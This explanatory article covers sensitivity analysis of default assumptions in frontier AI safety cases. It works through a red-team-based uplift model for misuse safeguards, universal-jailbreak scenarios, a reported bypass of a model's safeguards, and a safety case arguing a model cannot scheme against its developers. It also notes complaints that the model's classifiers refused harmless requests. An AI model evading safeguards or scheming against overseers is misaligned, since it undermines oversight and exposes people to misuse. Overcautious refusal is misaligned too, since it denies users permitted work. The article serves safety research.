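# Sensitivity analysis and default assumptions in AI safety cases

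## Safety cases, their default values and the question a sensitivity analysis answers

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1960s, and other hazardous industries followed. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Every safety case depends on values that someone chose, such as how many people will try to misuse the system, how often a safeguard stops them, and how sure the author must be of each claim. An analysis uses these default values unless someone changes them. Sensitivity analysis means changing them to see how much the result changes.

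### What a safety case contains

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to 1965, when British nuclear operators adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Instead of prescribing a design, the regulator began setting a safety goal and leaving the operator, who knew the plant best, to show how the plant met it. The Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and two railway disasters of the same period led to similar rules for offshore oil and rail.

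*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI safety case as having an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds: which model, with which safeguards, open to which users, and for how long. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

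Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the parts of a safety case in more detail. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for example that the model cannot carry out some harmful task. Evidence is a test result, a data set or another artefact that establishes a fact. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

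*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example whose top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the system would give no uplift to attackers who use conventional methods, meaning no added risk compared with the system's absence. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, in which the reason for considering the system safe is that it lacks the ability to do the harm. Other safety cases start from the premise that the system has the ability and rely on safeguards to contain it.

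A safety case gives managers a basis for deciding whether to train or release a model, helps engineering teams track the model's safety as it changes, and gives customers and governments something they can check. Buhl and colleagues add that writing the argument out exposes gaps in it. It also shows which evidence supports which claim, so if a safeguard stops working after release, the developer can identify the claims that depended on it.

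There is little proof that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopted them on face validity and that they can become mere paperwork, as a review warned after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers tend to assemble a safety case after the model exists, to justify releasing it, whereas safety engineers in other industries start the case with the design and maintain it until decommissioning. The timing matters because an author who already has the test results can, even in good faith, choose default values that make those results sufficient.

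### Four kinds of default

McClellan, writing about health risks, describes default options as generic approaches, based on general knowledge, that apply when there is no specific knowledge to the contrary. AI developers encounter gaps in specific knowledge throughout a safety case.

Some defaults in a safety case are numbers in a risk model. If a developer estimates that a refusal technique blocks a certain share of harmful requests, that share becomes an input to the model. Buhl and colleagues advise the developer to track the actual rate after deployment, because it may differ from the estimate. Models of AI misuse also use the number of attackers and their chance of success as inputs.

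Designing an evaluation means choosing how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, what score counts as a pass, and how much improvement over the tested version the results have to cover. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the last of these choices is a capability buffer that allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and for additional training with over 10% of the original pre-training compute. Once progress uses up the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

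Authors also attach confidence levels to claims, and these differ from any probability inside the claim. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun come true 19 times in 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's record rather than the weather. In a seven-component fragment of the cyber argument, they found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment would be roughly 70%.

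That multiplication is correct only for a model form in which all seven components have to hold and a failure in one gives no reason to expect a failure in another. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result is specific to this form, and that an argument in which several different lines of reasoning support the same claim might do better. Choices of model form are easy to overlook because they appear in a safety case as the shape of a diagram or an equation, not as a number that a reader could question.

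Readers may have trouble finding any of these values, and outsiders can't vary a default that the developer hasn't stated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% for clarity about its underlying assumptions. The company acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but referred to other work for the details instead of spelling them out in its own framework.

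### Three ways to choose a value

Where the data do not decide the matter, an author can fall back on a conservative bound, a best estimate or a convention.

A conservative assumption deliberately overstates the risk. Whoever adopts one has to show that it does, which can be hard. For example, if the criterion limits uplift, assuming that attackers are already highly competent without AI lowers the estimated uplift for a given level of risk with AI, even though the assumption looks pessimistic. This is because it attributes less of that risk to the AI.

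Conservative assumptions can also hide other risks that matter to a decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns of this in its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a model of how often a nuclear plant will suffer each kind of accident, and many widely accepted models lean conservative. Suppose a total risk has two parts, one conservatively set at 10 units and the other estimated at 0.1. Doubling the smaller part raises the total by about 1%, so an analyst would probably dismiss it. If the realistic value of the larger part is also 0.1, the same doubling raises the total by 50%.

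An author who uses a best estimate needs to give evidence that the value is realistic and state how far off it might be, because the estimate has no margin built in. Nuclear analysts add the margin separately, in a procedure called best estimate plus uncertainty.

An author who uses a conventional value does not have to justify it afresh, but does have to show that it suits the case. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) describes a published set of such values. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews a new chemical and does not know, for example, how much residue will stay in the process equipment, it may use a standard figure. The NRC accepts what it calls a consensus model only if the model has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used by the relevant experts. It accepts the model only for a specific application,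 because the model's limitations may be tolerable for one use and not for another.

Frontier AI has little of this to draw on. Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance each level of risk requires, and that AI developers have no equivalent. A value copied from an earlier AI safety case may have little support beyond precedent.

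Older fields never fully settled which approach to prefer. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, reports that some health-risk analysts wanted policymakers to set protective defaults that only a substantial body of evidence could displace, while others wanted scientists to identify defaults by professional consensus. A committee of the US National Academies that reviewed the EPA's methods in 1994 declined to recommend guiding principles, saying that the choice ultimately depends on policy judgements about how to respond to uncertainty. Members took opposing positions in two appendices to the report. One gave reasons for making conservatism part of the rationale for choosing and departing from defaults. The other called the debate over which conservative assumption to use a poor substitute for research that would reduce the need for any such assumption. An AI developer who describes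 a default as "conservative" or "realistic" has taken a side in the same dispute, and a reviewer can reasonably ask for the reasons behind that choice.

### Robust conclusions and justified defaults

A result passes or fails only against an acceptance criterion, which consists of a limit and the statistic that must meet it. In Buhl and colleagues' sample, risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 10⁻⁷ a year. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to state and justify their own criteria. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these must include measurable risk tiers, with safety margins for capabilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that people may circumvent. The statistic can matter as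 much as the limit. Many of the guidelines the NRC uses apply to the mean. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly probability of a harmful event is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. Against a limit of 1 in 1,000, the most likely value passes easily, the mean fails narrowly at about 1.1 in 1,000, and the 95th percentile is ten times the limit.

Once a criterion is fixed, an analyst can ask whether the safety conclusion still holds under plausible changes to a default. This is a different question from whether the default is correct, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

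A hypothetical safety case assumes by default that a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests, and its criterion tolerates up to 5% getting through. The analyst tries every blocking rate from 98% to 99.5%. The share that gets through varies fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%, but the verdict does not change. This finding is useful because nobody needs to settle whether the rate is 98.4% or 99.1%. However, it is not evidence for the 99% default, since every value in the range leads to the same verdict, and it does not show that the true rate lies in that range. If a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguard, lowers the rate to 90%, then 10% of harmful requests get through and the safety case fails.

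Conversely, a well-justified default can leave a conclusion fragile. Careful measurement might establish a blocking rate of 95.5%, but a change of half a percentage point would overturn the conclusion.

A flat response therefore means that the analyst must justify the range, here 98% to 99.5%, rather than the default. If the range comes from repeated runs of one set of test prompts, it covers chance variation against known attacks but leaves out attackers who adapt. Testers with the time and incentive to invent new attacks would supply a better lower end, as would records from actual use. A range can also be too wide to help, since every safeguard fails the criterion at some rate between 99% and zero. It is often more informative to find the rate at which the verdict changes, here 95%, and then argue from evidence that the true rate will stay above it.

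Economists who study cause and effect from observational data use the term "breakdown point" for the point at which a conclusion no longer holds. Masten and Poirier (2022) showed that a widely reported measure of robustness can look reassuringly large even when a much smaller value is enough to reverse the sign of the result. A breakdown point is therefore informative only if the analyst has calculated it for the failure that matters to the decision.

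A range can also become invalid over time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a justification for how long a safety case stays valid. The Google DeepMind case under review argued that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. But situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, makes a model a better product, as do some of the abilities that underlie stealth and deception. The developer is therefore working to strengthen the capabilities whose absence the argument relies on. A range that covered every plausible test score in the month of the evaluation may become too narrow before the end of the period for which the developer claims safety.

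Doubt about the blocking rate is parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers put into a model. Structural uncertainty concerns the model's form, meaning its variables, its equations and what it leaves out. The NRC divides structural uncertainty into model uncertainty, where several approaches are available and none is clearly right, and completeness uncertainty, where the model omits a source of risk. It acknowledges that numbers and form can be hard to separate, since changing a parameter is sometimes little more than a subtle change in the model, but it still treats them differently. Analysts give parameters probability distributions and carry these through the calculation, while for a doubtful model they check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. A blocking rate lies between 0 and 100%, so an analyst can step through the values. The assumption that two safeguards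 fail independently has no such obvious scale. To test it, an analyst has to write another model in which a single jailbreak defeats both, then run the safety case again.

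## A worked safety case: the defaults in a model of AI misuse

A developer whose model has dangerous abilities cannot argue that the model is unable to cause harm. It would need to argue instead that safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out that argument for a hypothetical developer and AI assistant. The team included researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They leave the type of harm open, so damage could mean deaths or financial losses. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI presents the case as one path among several and expects some developers to need stricter thresholds or different threat models.

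The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards on, adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm. Because the claim is about expected harm, the relevant statistic is the mean. The developer obtains T by putting a number on the qualitative risk levels in its own safety policy.

### From red-team hours to the cost of evading safeguards

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm. The developer then pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards and obtain answers. The assistant is trained to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers screen requests and responses. The developer checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and patches known weaknesses every 24 hours. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve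 that relates hours spent on evasion to requests fulfilled.

Banning red teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate red team tries to get past the identity checks to estimate how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

Most of these choices make the red team's job easier than a real attacker's. Red teamers can pick the easiest requests first and submit wrong answers without penalty. The developer hires them for their skill at evasion, pays a bonus for success, and excludes anyone with equity in the company because they might prefer the model to pass.

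The patching schedule needs more scrutiny. In the test, the developer patches weaknesses after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Real users would face only the 24-hour cycle. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative because, in the experts' assessment, a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, a real attacker might collect ten before the next patch while the red teamer collected only three, and the test would overstate how well the safeguards work.

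### The equations

The uplift model turns the red team's results into expected damage per year. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts per year | Threat-model experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat-model experts |
| T_effort | Time an attacker puts into an attempt, a random quantity with probability density f(t) | Threat-model experts |
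| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant deployed | Threat-model experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests, a random quantity | Red-team evaluation |
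| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E |

The paper writes T for both the threshold and the time invested; the label T_effort keeps them apart.

The developer starts with the risk in a world without the assistant:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success per attempt over all possible lengths of effort, weighting each length by how likely an attacker is to work that long. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives expected damage per year.

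The paper prints p_pre in this formula, but the term should be p_none according to its definitions. This looks like a slip, since the paper defines p_none but doesn't use it in any of its four equations. As printed, the formula would subtract the risk of an unprotected assistant from the risk of a protected one. Because safeguards only add time to an attempt, the added risk could never be above zero, and every safeguarded model would pass.

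Next comes the risk from the assistant before safeguards. The paper gives no separate equation for it, but the same formula applies with the pre-safeguard curve:

R_pre = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

To add the safeguards, the developer stretches that curve along the time axis:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests a day reaches request number r after r/Q days. With safeguards, the same attacker reaches that request E(r) days later, with the same chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice makes three requests a day and needs 90 answers, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice takes until day 90 to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 30. If the evasion time builds up evenly, a novice who gives up after 30 days will have only 30 answers.

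The risk after safeguards follows, and with it the uplift U:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

Safeguards therefore reduce risk in this model only by delaying attackers until some give up. An attacker who never gives up eventually reaches the same chance of success as one with an unprotected assistant, so f(t), the experts' estimate of how long people persist, matters as much as anything the red team measures. The equations also don't specify how to choose E(r), which varies between red teamers. A developer who uses the average curve will calculate a lower risk than one who uses the fastest red teamer's.

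### Six assumptions about attackers

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". They do not explain how each might fail, so the right-hand column of the table gives one plausible way for each.

| Assumption | How it could understate the risk |
|---|---|
| A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed | An assistant without working safeguards makes a faster route possible |
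| A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly | News of a capable assistant or a jailbreak draws in more people |
| Attempts are independent of each other | One attacker's success teaches others how to succeed |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | The assistant also leads to more attempts or more damage per success |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Novices find substitute requests that the safeguards miss |
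| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | A novice with a working jailbreak benefits from asking far more |

If attempts tended to succeed or fail together rather than independently, but each kept its own chance of success, expected damage would stay the same. The chance of a very bad year would rise, and a criterion based on the mean would not reflect that increase.

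The fixed number of attempts is more doubtful, because the formulas use the same *a* with and without the assistant. Righetti's comparable model of attacks by individuals, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), roughly doubles the share of people who would attempt an attack in a given year once AI could coach them, both for those with a science or engineering degree and for the general population. The cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Steve Barrett and 19 co-authors, 2025) also let AI change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and how much harm they cause. A developer could keep the simpler equation and make it more conservative by setting *a* at the level expected after deployment. But because *a* multiplies both terms of the difference, this would also subtract the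 expected damage of some attempts that would never have happened without the assistant.

### Two weeks, $30,000 and one month

Three figures set the scope of the case. A misuse attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. A novice is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 available. The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.

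The paper introduces the two weeks and the $30,000 as definitions and does not derive either. Both determine which attempts the model counts. If someone could cause the harm in ten days with a jailbroken assistant, the model would not count that attempt, however carefully the other inputs were estimated. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits harms that take days or weeks of interaction with the assistant, and they leave faster ones as an open problem.

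The money limit excludes funded groups and experienced attackers. The safety case covers them with a separate claim that the assistant can push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along the chosen path. The evidence for that claim is an expert assessment of the capability tests. The limit also affects the safeguards, because the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice might pay the price. A higher limit would require it to buy more expensive ones.

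Clymer and colleagues call the one-month grace period arbitrary. It is a placeholder for the time a real developer would conservatively expect to need. They still test it with a simulation.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The simulation models what would happen if a universal jailbreak appeared after release. Such a jailbreak works on any request, takes little skill to use and gives answers as good as unrestricted access would. The program starts misuse attempts at random times. Each attempt follows the safeguarded success curve until the jailbreak appears, after which the attacker has in effect an assistant without safeguards.

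Some attackers will be partway through when this happens. The program moves them to the point on the unprotected curve with the same chance of success and continues from there. In the earlier invented example, a novice on day 90 with safeguards is as far along as one on day 30 without them. If the safeguards fail on day 90, that novice's next day counts as day 31 of unprotected use. Repeating the simulation many times shows how annual risk changes over the months.

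In the authors' run, risk passes T three months after the jailbreak appears and later levels off. They conclude that a one-month response is fast enough, since the developer can restrict access even if it finds no technical fix. The run also assumes that an assistant with failed safeguards behaves like one that never had any, that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on the current chance of success and on which assistant is available, and that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when. A widely publicised jailbreak could easily violate the last assumption.

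The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix also appears to double-count the chance of success accumulated before the jailbreak, adding it to a figure that already includes it. If the program behind the published run does the same, it overstates the risk, and the true delay for those inputs would be longer than three months.

More important, the three months come from a single set of example inputs. The delay depends on how quickly a novice makes progress with an unprotected model and on how close the risk already was to the limit. Suppose that risk climbs by 25 units a month after a jailbreak and that the limit is 100. The developer has three months to respond if risk starts at 25 units, but only about 12 days if it starts at 90, when a one-month response is too slow. A developer could pass the pre-deployment test in either position, so the grace period is safe only with some minimum margin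 below the limit, which the paper does not state.

It is also unclear when the month begins. The safety case commits the developer to a correction within one month of identifying the risk, while the simulation's three months run from the day the jailbreak appears. On that reading, the developer has up to two months to notice the risk. But a footnote describes the month as the time needed to both notice the risk and mitigate it, which is much harder to do.

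An episode from June 2026 gives some idea of how fast a company can act. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, which it believed was prompted by a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time, as Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It therefore took Anthropic well under a month to cut off access and repair a known weakness. But the government forced the suspension, and outside researchers found the bypass, which was far from universal, so the episode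 is weak evidence about how quickly a developer would notice a universal jailbreak or whether it would cut off paying customers based on its own risk estimate.

### What "expert assessment" supports

The safety case needs evidence that the six assumptions are conservative and that the experts have estimated the inputs conservatively. The only evidence it lists for either claim is "Expert assessment". It lists the same evidence for the assumptions of the simulation and for the claim that the harmful requests are representative.

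Some of this is unavoidable in a template, because a hypothetical developer has no real estimates to defend. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer who copied the template would still have to add how many experts took part, what they knew, how they arrived at their numbers and how much they disagreed.

The paper contains no parameter sweep in its main text or six appendices. The simulation varies only the failure of the safeguards and keeps every other input at its example value. An accompanying website hosts an interactive version of the model and the settings behind the published run. Readers can try their own values there, but a developer relying on the model would still have to report which values it tried and whether any of them changed the verdict. Clymer and colleagues advise caution where a safety case is highly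 sensitive to details of the uplift model, but they provide no test for that sensitivity.

Righetti's model multiplies the number of people who could carry out an attack by their willingness to try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the resulting deaths. He published a value for each input and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times and records the spread of results. He estimated that AI able to coach attackers in both laboratory work and planning, without further safeguards, would raise expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records then gave their own estimates for the same scenario, with a median of 8,000 and a range of 550 to 250,000.

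The reviewers' central estimate is not far from Righetti's, but both ranges span a factor of more than 250. A safety case that recorded only "expert assessment" could have relied on any value in those ranges. If the limit were 10,000 deaths a year, Righetti's central estimate would fail and the reviewers' would pass. Righetti stresses that any such assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement, and agreement among a dozen people who have read the same report is limited evidence that they are right. Stating the ranges does let readers see how uncertain the inputs are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns this practice into a standard procedure that represents experts' uncertainty about each input as a probability distribution and uses simulation to carry the distributions through to the total risk.

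### How conservative should the defaults be?

Clymer and colleagues deal with uncertainty mainly by choosing conservative values. The developer only has to show that risk is below T, so if a deliberately high estimate is still below T, nobody needs to know the true figure. Experts who disagree about the most likely value may also all accept the same upper bound. This makes the approach well suited to a subject with little data. It also saves work, and the paper's appendix presents several simplifications that make the case less realistic but easier to write and check.

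The authors also raise an objection to their own approach. They write that evaluations that are too conservative "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden AI companies for no benefit. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a developer who doubles the number of attempts, the damage per success and the average gain in success probability, each for the sake of caution, raises the estimated uplift eightfold. The estimate may then exceed T even though the actual risk is far below it, and people who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

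Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows a related drawback, although the cautious choice there was a safeguard setting, not an input to a risk model. Anthropic gave its cyber classifiers a wide "safety margin", which it says includes many harmless uses it would prefer to allow. A wide margin makes jailbreaks harder because a request must look clearly safe to get through. Users complained that the model refused too much, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter flags harmless coding requests even more often.

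A developer can make the estimate less conservative by learning more about how a real attack would unfold. Clymer and colleagues suggest modelling how an attacker's need for answers changes over the course of an attempt, instead of using a constant upper bound, or giving red teamers requests in the order a real attacker would need them. Assigning the requests in random order would take less threat modelling, but they warn that this could be too permissive if the random order is easier than the real one. Loosening a conservative assumption can therefore take the estimate below the true risk without anyone noticing.

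Assuming that attackers are more persistent can backfire in the same way as assuming that they are already competent without AI. It lowers the estimated uplift if it raises R_none by more than R_post. Suppose a novice's chance of success after three months of work is 1% without the assistant and 3% with it, and after two years is 10% without it and 11% with it. Assuming that everyone works for two years instead of three months makes the attackers far more dangerous but cuts the assistant's measured contribution from two percentage points to one.

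Conservative defaults therefore work best as a first pass. If the estimate stays below the limit and the developer has shown that each choice raises the estimated uplift, these defaults settle the question with little work. An estimate above the limit settles very little, because either the assistant is dangerous or the calculation is overcautious. The developer then has to find which inputs pushed the estimate over the limit and replace them with better-supported values. Clymer and colleagues leave it to future work to develop reliable evaluations that are not highly conservative.

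### A simplified example

The full model is too complex to check quickly by hand. The following invented example keeps the structure of the uplift model, but replaces each success curve with a single average chance of success and the red team's curves with a single percentage.

| Input | Symbol | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts per year | a | 10 |
| Damage per successful attempt | D | 1,000 units |
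| Chance of success without the assistant | p_none | 1% |
| Chance of success with the assistant, before safeguards | p_pre | 5% |
| Share of the rise in success that safeguards remove | s | 90% |
| Limit on added risk per year | T | 100 units |

Without the assistant, expected damage is 10 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 100 units a year. An assistant without safeguards raises it to 10 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 500 units, so the added risk is 400, four times the limit. Safeguards remove 90% of the four-point rise in success, which leaves a chance of 1.4% and expected damage of 140 units. The added risk is the difference between 140 and 100:

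U = a × D × (p_pre − p_none) × (1 − s) = 10 × 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 40 units

The assistant passes because 40 is below 100. The limit applies to added risk, so the 100 units of damage expected without the assistant do not count toward it.

The example keeps the assumption that the assistant does not change the number of attempts or the damage per success. It also leaves out time, including the grace period and how long attackers persist. In the full model, safeguards work by adding hours to an attempt, and the 90% would be calculated. It would depend on the red team's curves and on the experts' estimate of how long attackers persist, so a developer could not defend it with red-team results alone.

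## Varying one assumption at a time

The simplest way to do a sensitivity analysis is to change one input, keep the others at their defaults and record how much the result changes. Analysts call this one-at-a-time variation, and in many fields they use little else. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on real options, a method of valuing investments, and found that most of the sensitivity analysis in them varied one input at a time. In a safety case, the method shows which single default would overturn the verdict if it were wrong.

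### The procedure

The analyst starts by fixing a baseline, which in a safety case is the set of default values. Grossman (2008), in *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics*, advises choosing typical or reasonable values and adds that they need not be perfect, since the analysis will vary them. He also warns that analysts who already favour a conclusion commonly choose a baseline that makes it look attractive.

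Next, the analyst chooses a low and a high value for each input. Using the same percentage for every input makes the results easy to compare, but Kozlova and Yeomans point out that this is rarely realistic. The number of attackers might be uncertain by a factor of ten, while a measured blocking rate might be uncertain by a few percentage points. Ranges based on evidence are more informative, but they give the analyst more freedom. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, warn that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output falls where they want it. A reviewer should therefore check whether the ranges are too narrow or too wide before looking at the results.

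The analyst then sets one input to its low value and recalculates the result, does the same with its high value, and returns the input to its default before starting on the next. Finally, the analyst ranks the inputs by how much each one changed the result.

A range plot, usually called a tornado diagram, shows the ranking. Each input has a horizontal bar that runs from the result at its low value to the result at its high value, and a vertical line marks the baseline. The longest bar is at the top and the shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape. For a safety case, it helps to draw a second line at the limit. An input whose bar crosses that line can change the verdict by itself. Each bar uses only two values of the input, so the plot can miss a result that rises and then falls between them.

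Elasticity measures how strongly the result responds to a small change in an input:

elasticity = percentage change in the result ÷ percentage change in the input

If the elasticity is 1, raising the input by 1% raises the result by 1%. Elasticity has no units, so an analyst can compare the effect of changing the number of attackers with the effect of changing a sum of money. In *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, Qian and Mahdi (2020) call elasticity the relative sensitivity index and note that it ignores how uncertain each input is. An input with a high elasticity may matter little if testers have measured it precisely.

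Elasticities can also change with the baseline. Qian and Mahdi demonstrate the one-at-a-time method on the model Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, with every input set to 0.1. Raising X₄ by 10% raises Y by 8.33%, while raising X₁ by 10% raises it by 1.75%. If every input starts at 0.9 instead, the same increases raise Y by about 3.6% for X₄ and 6.8% for X₁, which reverses their order. An analyst who chose the wrong default could therefore also misjudge which default matters most.

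The break-even value of an input is the value at which the result reaches the limit, with every other input at its default. The 95% blocking rate in the first section's example was a break-even value. Grossman describes the calculation as working backwards from a desired output to the input that produces it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends a similar approach for models that link uncertain events by their probabilities, in which the analyst varies the starting probabilities to find which ones have the most effect and how much change in each is tolerable. An analyst cannot make a break-even value look better by choosing a narrow range, because the value does not depend on a range.

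### Halving and doubling the simplified example

The simplified example in the previous section multiplies four factors to get an added risk of 40 units a year, against a limit of 100. The table shows what happens when an analyst halves or doubles one factor and leaves the other three alone.

| Factor | Default | Added risk if halved | Added risk if doubled | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
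| Misuse attempts per year (a) | 10 | 20 | 80 | 25 |
| Damage per successful attempt (D) | 1,000 units | 20 | 80 | 2,500 units |
| Rise in the chance of success due to the assistant (p_pre − p_none) | 4 points | 20 | 80 | 10 points |
| Share of that rise remaining after safeguards (1 − s) | 10% | 20 | 80 | 25% |

Every result is between 20 and 80 units, so no single change takes the added risk over the limit, and the safety case appears robust. The break-even multiplier is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5, so any one of the four factors could be up to 2.5 times its default before the verdict changed. The multiplier is the same for every factor because the model multiplies the factors together.

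Whether a margin of 2.5 is comfortable depends on the evidence for each factor. It might be ample for a quantity the developer has counted, but it is small compared with the disagreement among Righetti's reviewers, whose estimates of yearly deaths differed by a factor of more than 250. The safeguards would reach their break-even value if they removed 75% of the rise in success instead of 90%. A universal jailbreak could stop them from removing any of it, which would return the added risk to 400 units.

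All four bars in the range plot have the same length because every factor has the same relative range, so the plot does not rank the factors. Suppose instead that incident records narrow the number of attempts to between 8 and 12, while experts' estimates of damage run from 300 to 3,000 units. The bar for attempts then runs from 32 to 48 units and the bar for damage from 12 to 120. Damage now ranks first and can overturn the verdict on its own, although the equation and the defaults have not changed.

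The result also depends on how the analyst expresses an input. The table varies the share of the rise that remains after safeguards, which is 10%, but an analyst could equally vary s, the share that safeguards remove, which is 90%. Halving s to 45% leaves 55% of the rise in place and gives 220 units, more than twice the limit. The elasticity is 1 for the remaining share and −9 for s, since a 1% fall in s, from 90% to 89.1%, raises the remaining share by 9%, from 10% to 10.9%. The break-even point is the same either way, because removing 75% of the rise means leaving 25%. This makes it easier to interpret than a statement that the result held under halving and doubling.

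Dividing an input into parts can hide its importance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends breaking large inputs into smaller ones, partly because experts find these easier to estimate and partly because the finer model shows where research would most reduce uncertainty. Suppose damage per attempt could be anywhere from a quarter of its default to four times its default. Varying it as one input raises the added risk to as much as 160 units, and the case fails. If the analyst instead splits it into the number of victims and the loss per victim, and varies each alone from half its default to double, the added risk never exceeds 80. The case now passes every single-input test, even though the analyst has no new evidence about damage. A developer who splits an input should also report the range for the original input.

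### Why analysts keep using it

One-at-a-time variation needs few calculations. With four inputs, each with a low, default and high value, it takes nine runs, one at the baseline and two more per input. Trying every combination would take 81. With ten inputs, the figures are 21 and 59,049. The difference is minor for an equation in a spreadsheet, but it matters when each run requires a week of model evaluations.

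The results are also easy to explain. Saltelli and colleagues, who are among the method's strongest critics, grant that if an analyst changes only one input, any change in the output must come from that input. A reviewer who disagrees with the range used for one input can redo the analysis for that input alone. If a scenario changes five assumptions at once and the safety case fails, the reviewer may not be able to tell which assumption caused the failure.

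A third use is finding mistakes. Saltelli and colleagues mention that an unexpectedly strong response to an input can reveal an error in the model or its code. Doubling the number of attackers would expose the misprint in Clymer and colleagues' formula for risk without the assistant, because the estimated added risk would fall instead of rising.

The method's main limitation is that it cannot show how inputs act together. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that it misses effects even in a simple product, such as quantity times price, and the simplified example is a product of four factors. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the resources that AI video generation consumes, acknowledges that its range plots have this problem. Each plot holds the other inputs at their medians, so it cannot show compounding between inputs, and the ranking could be an artefact of the design. For the overall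 spread of its results, the study relies on a separate simulation that varies all the inputs.

### Changing the judge in an AI audit

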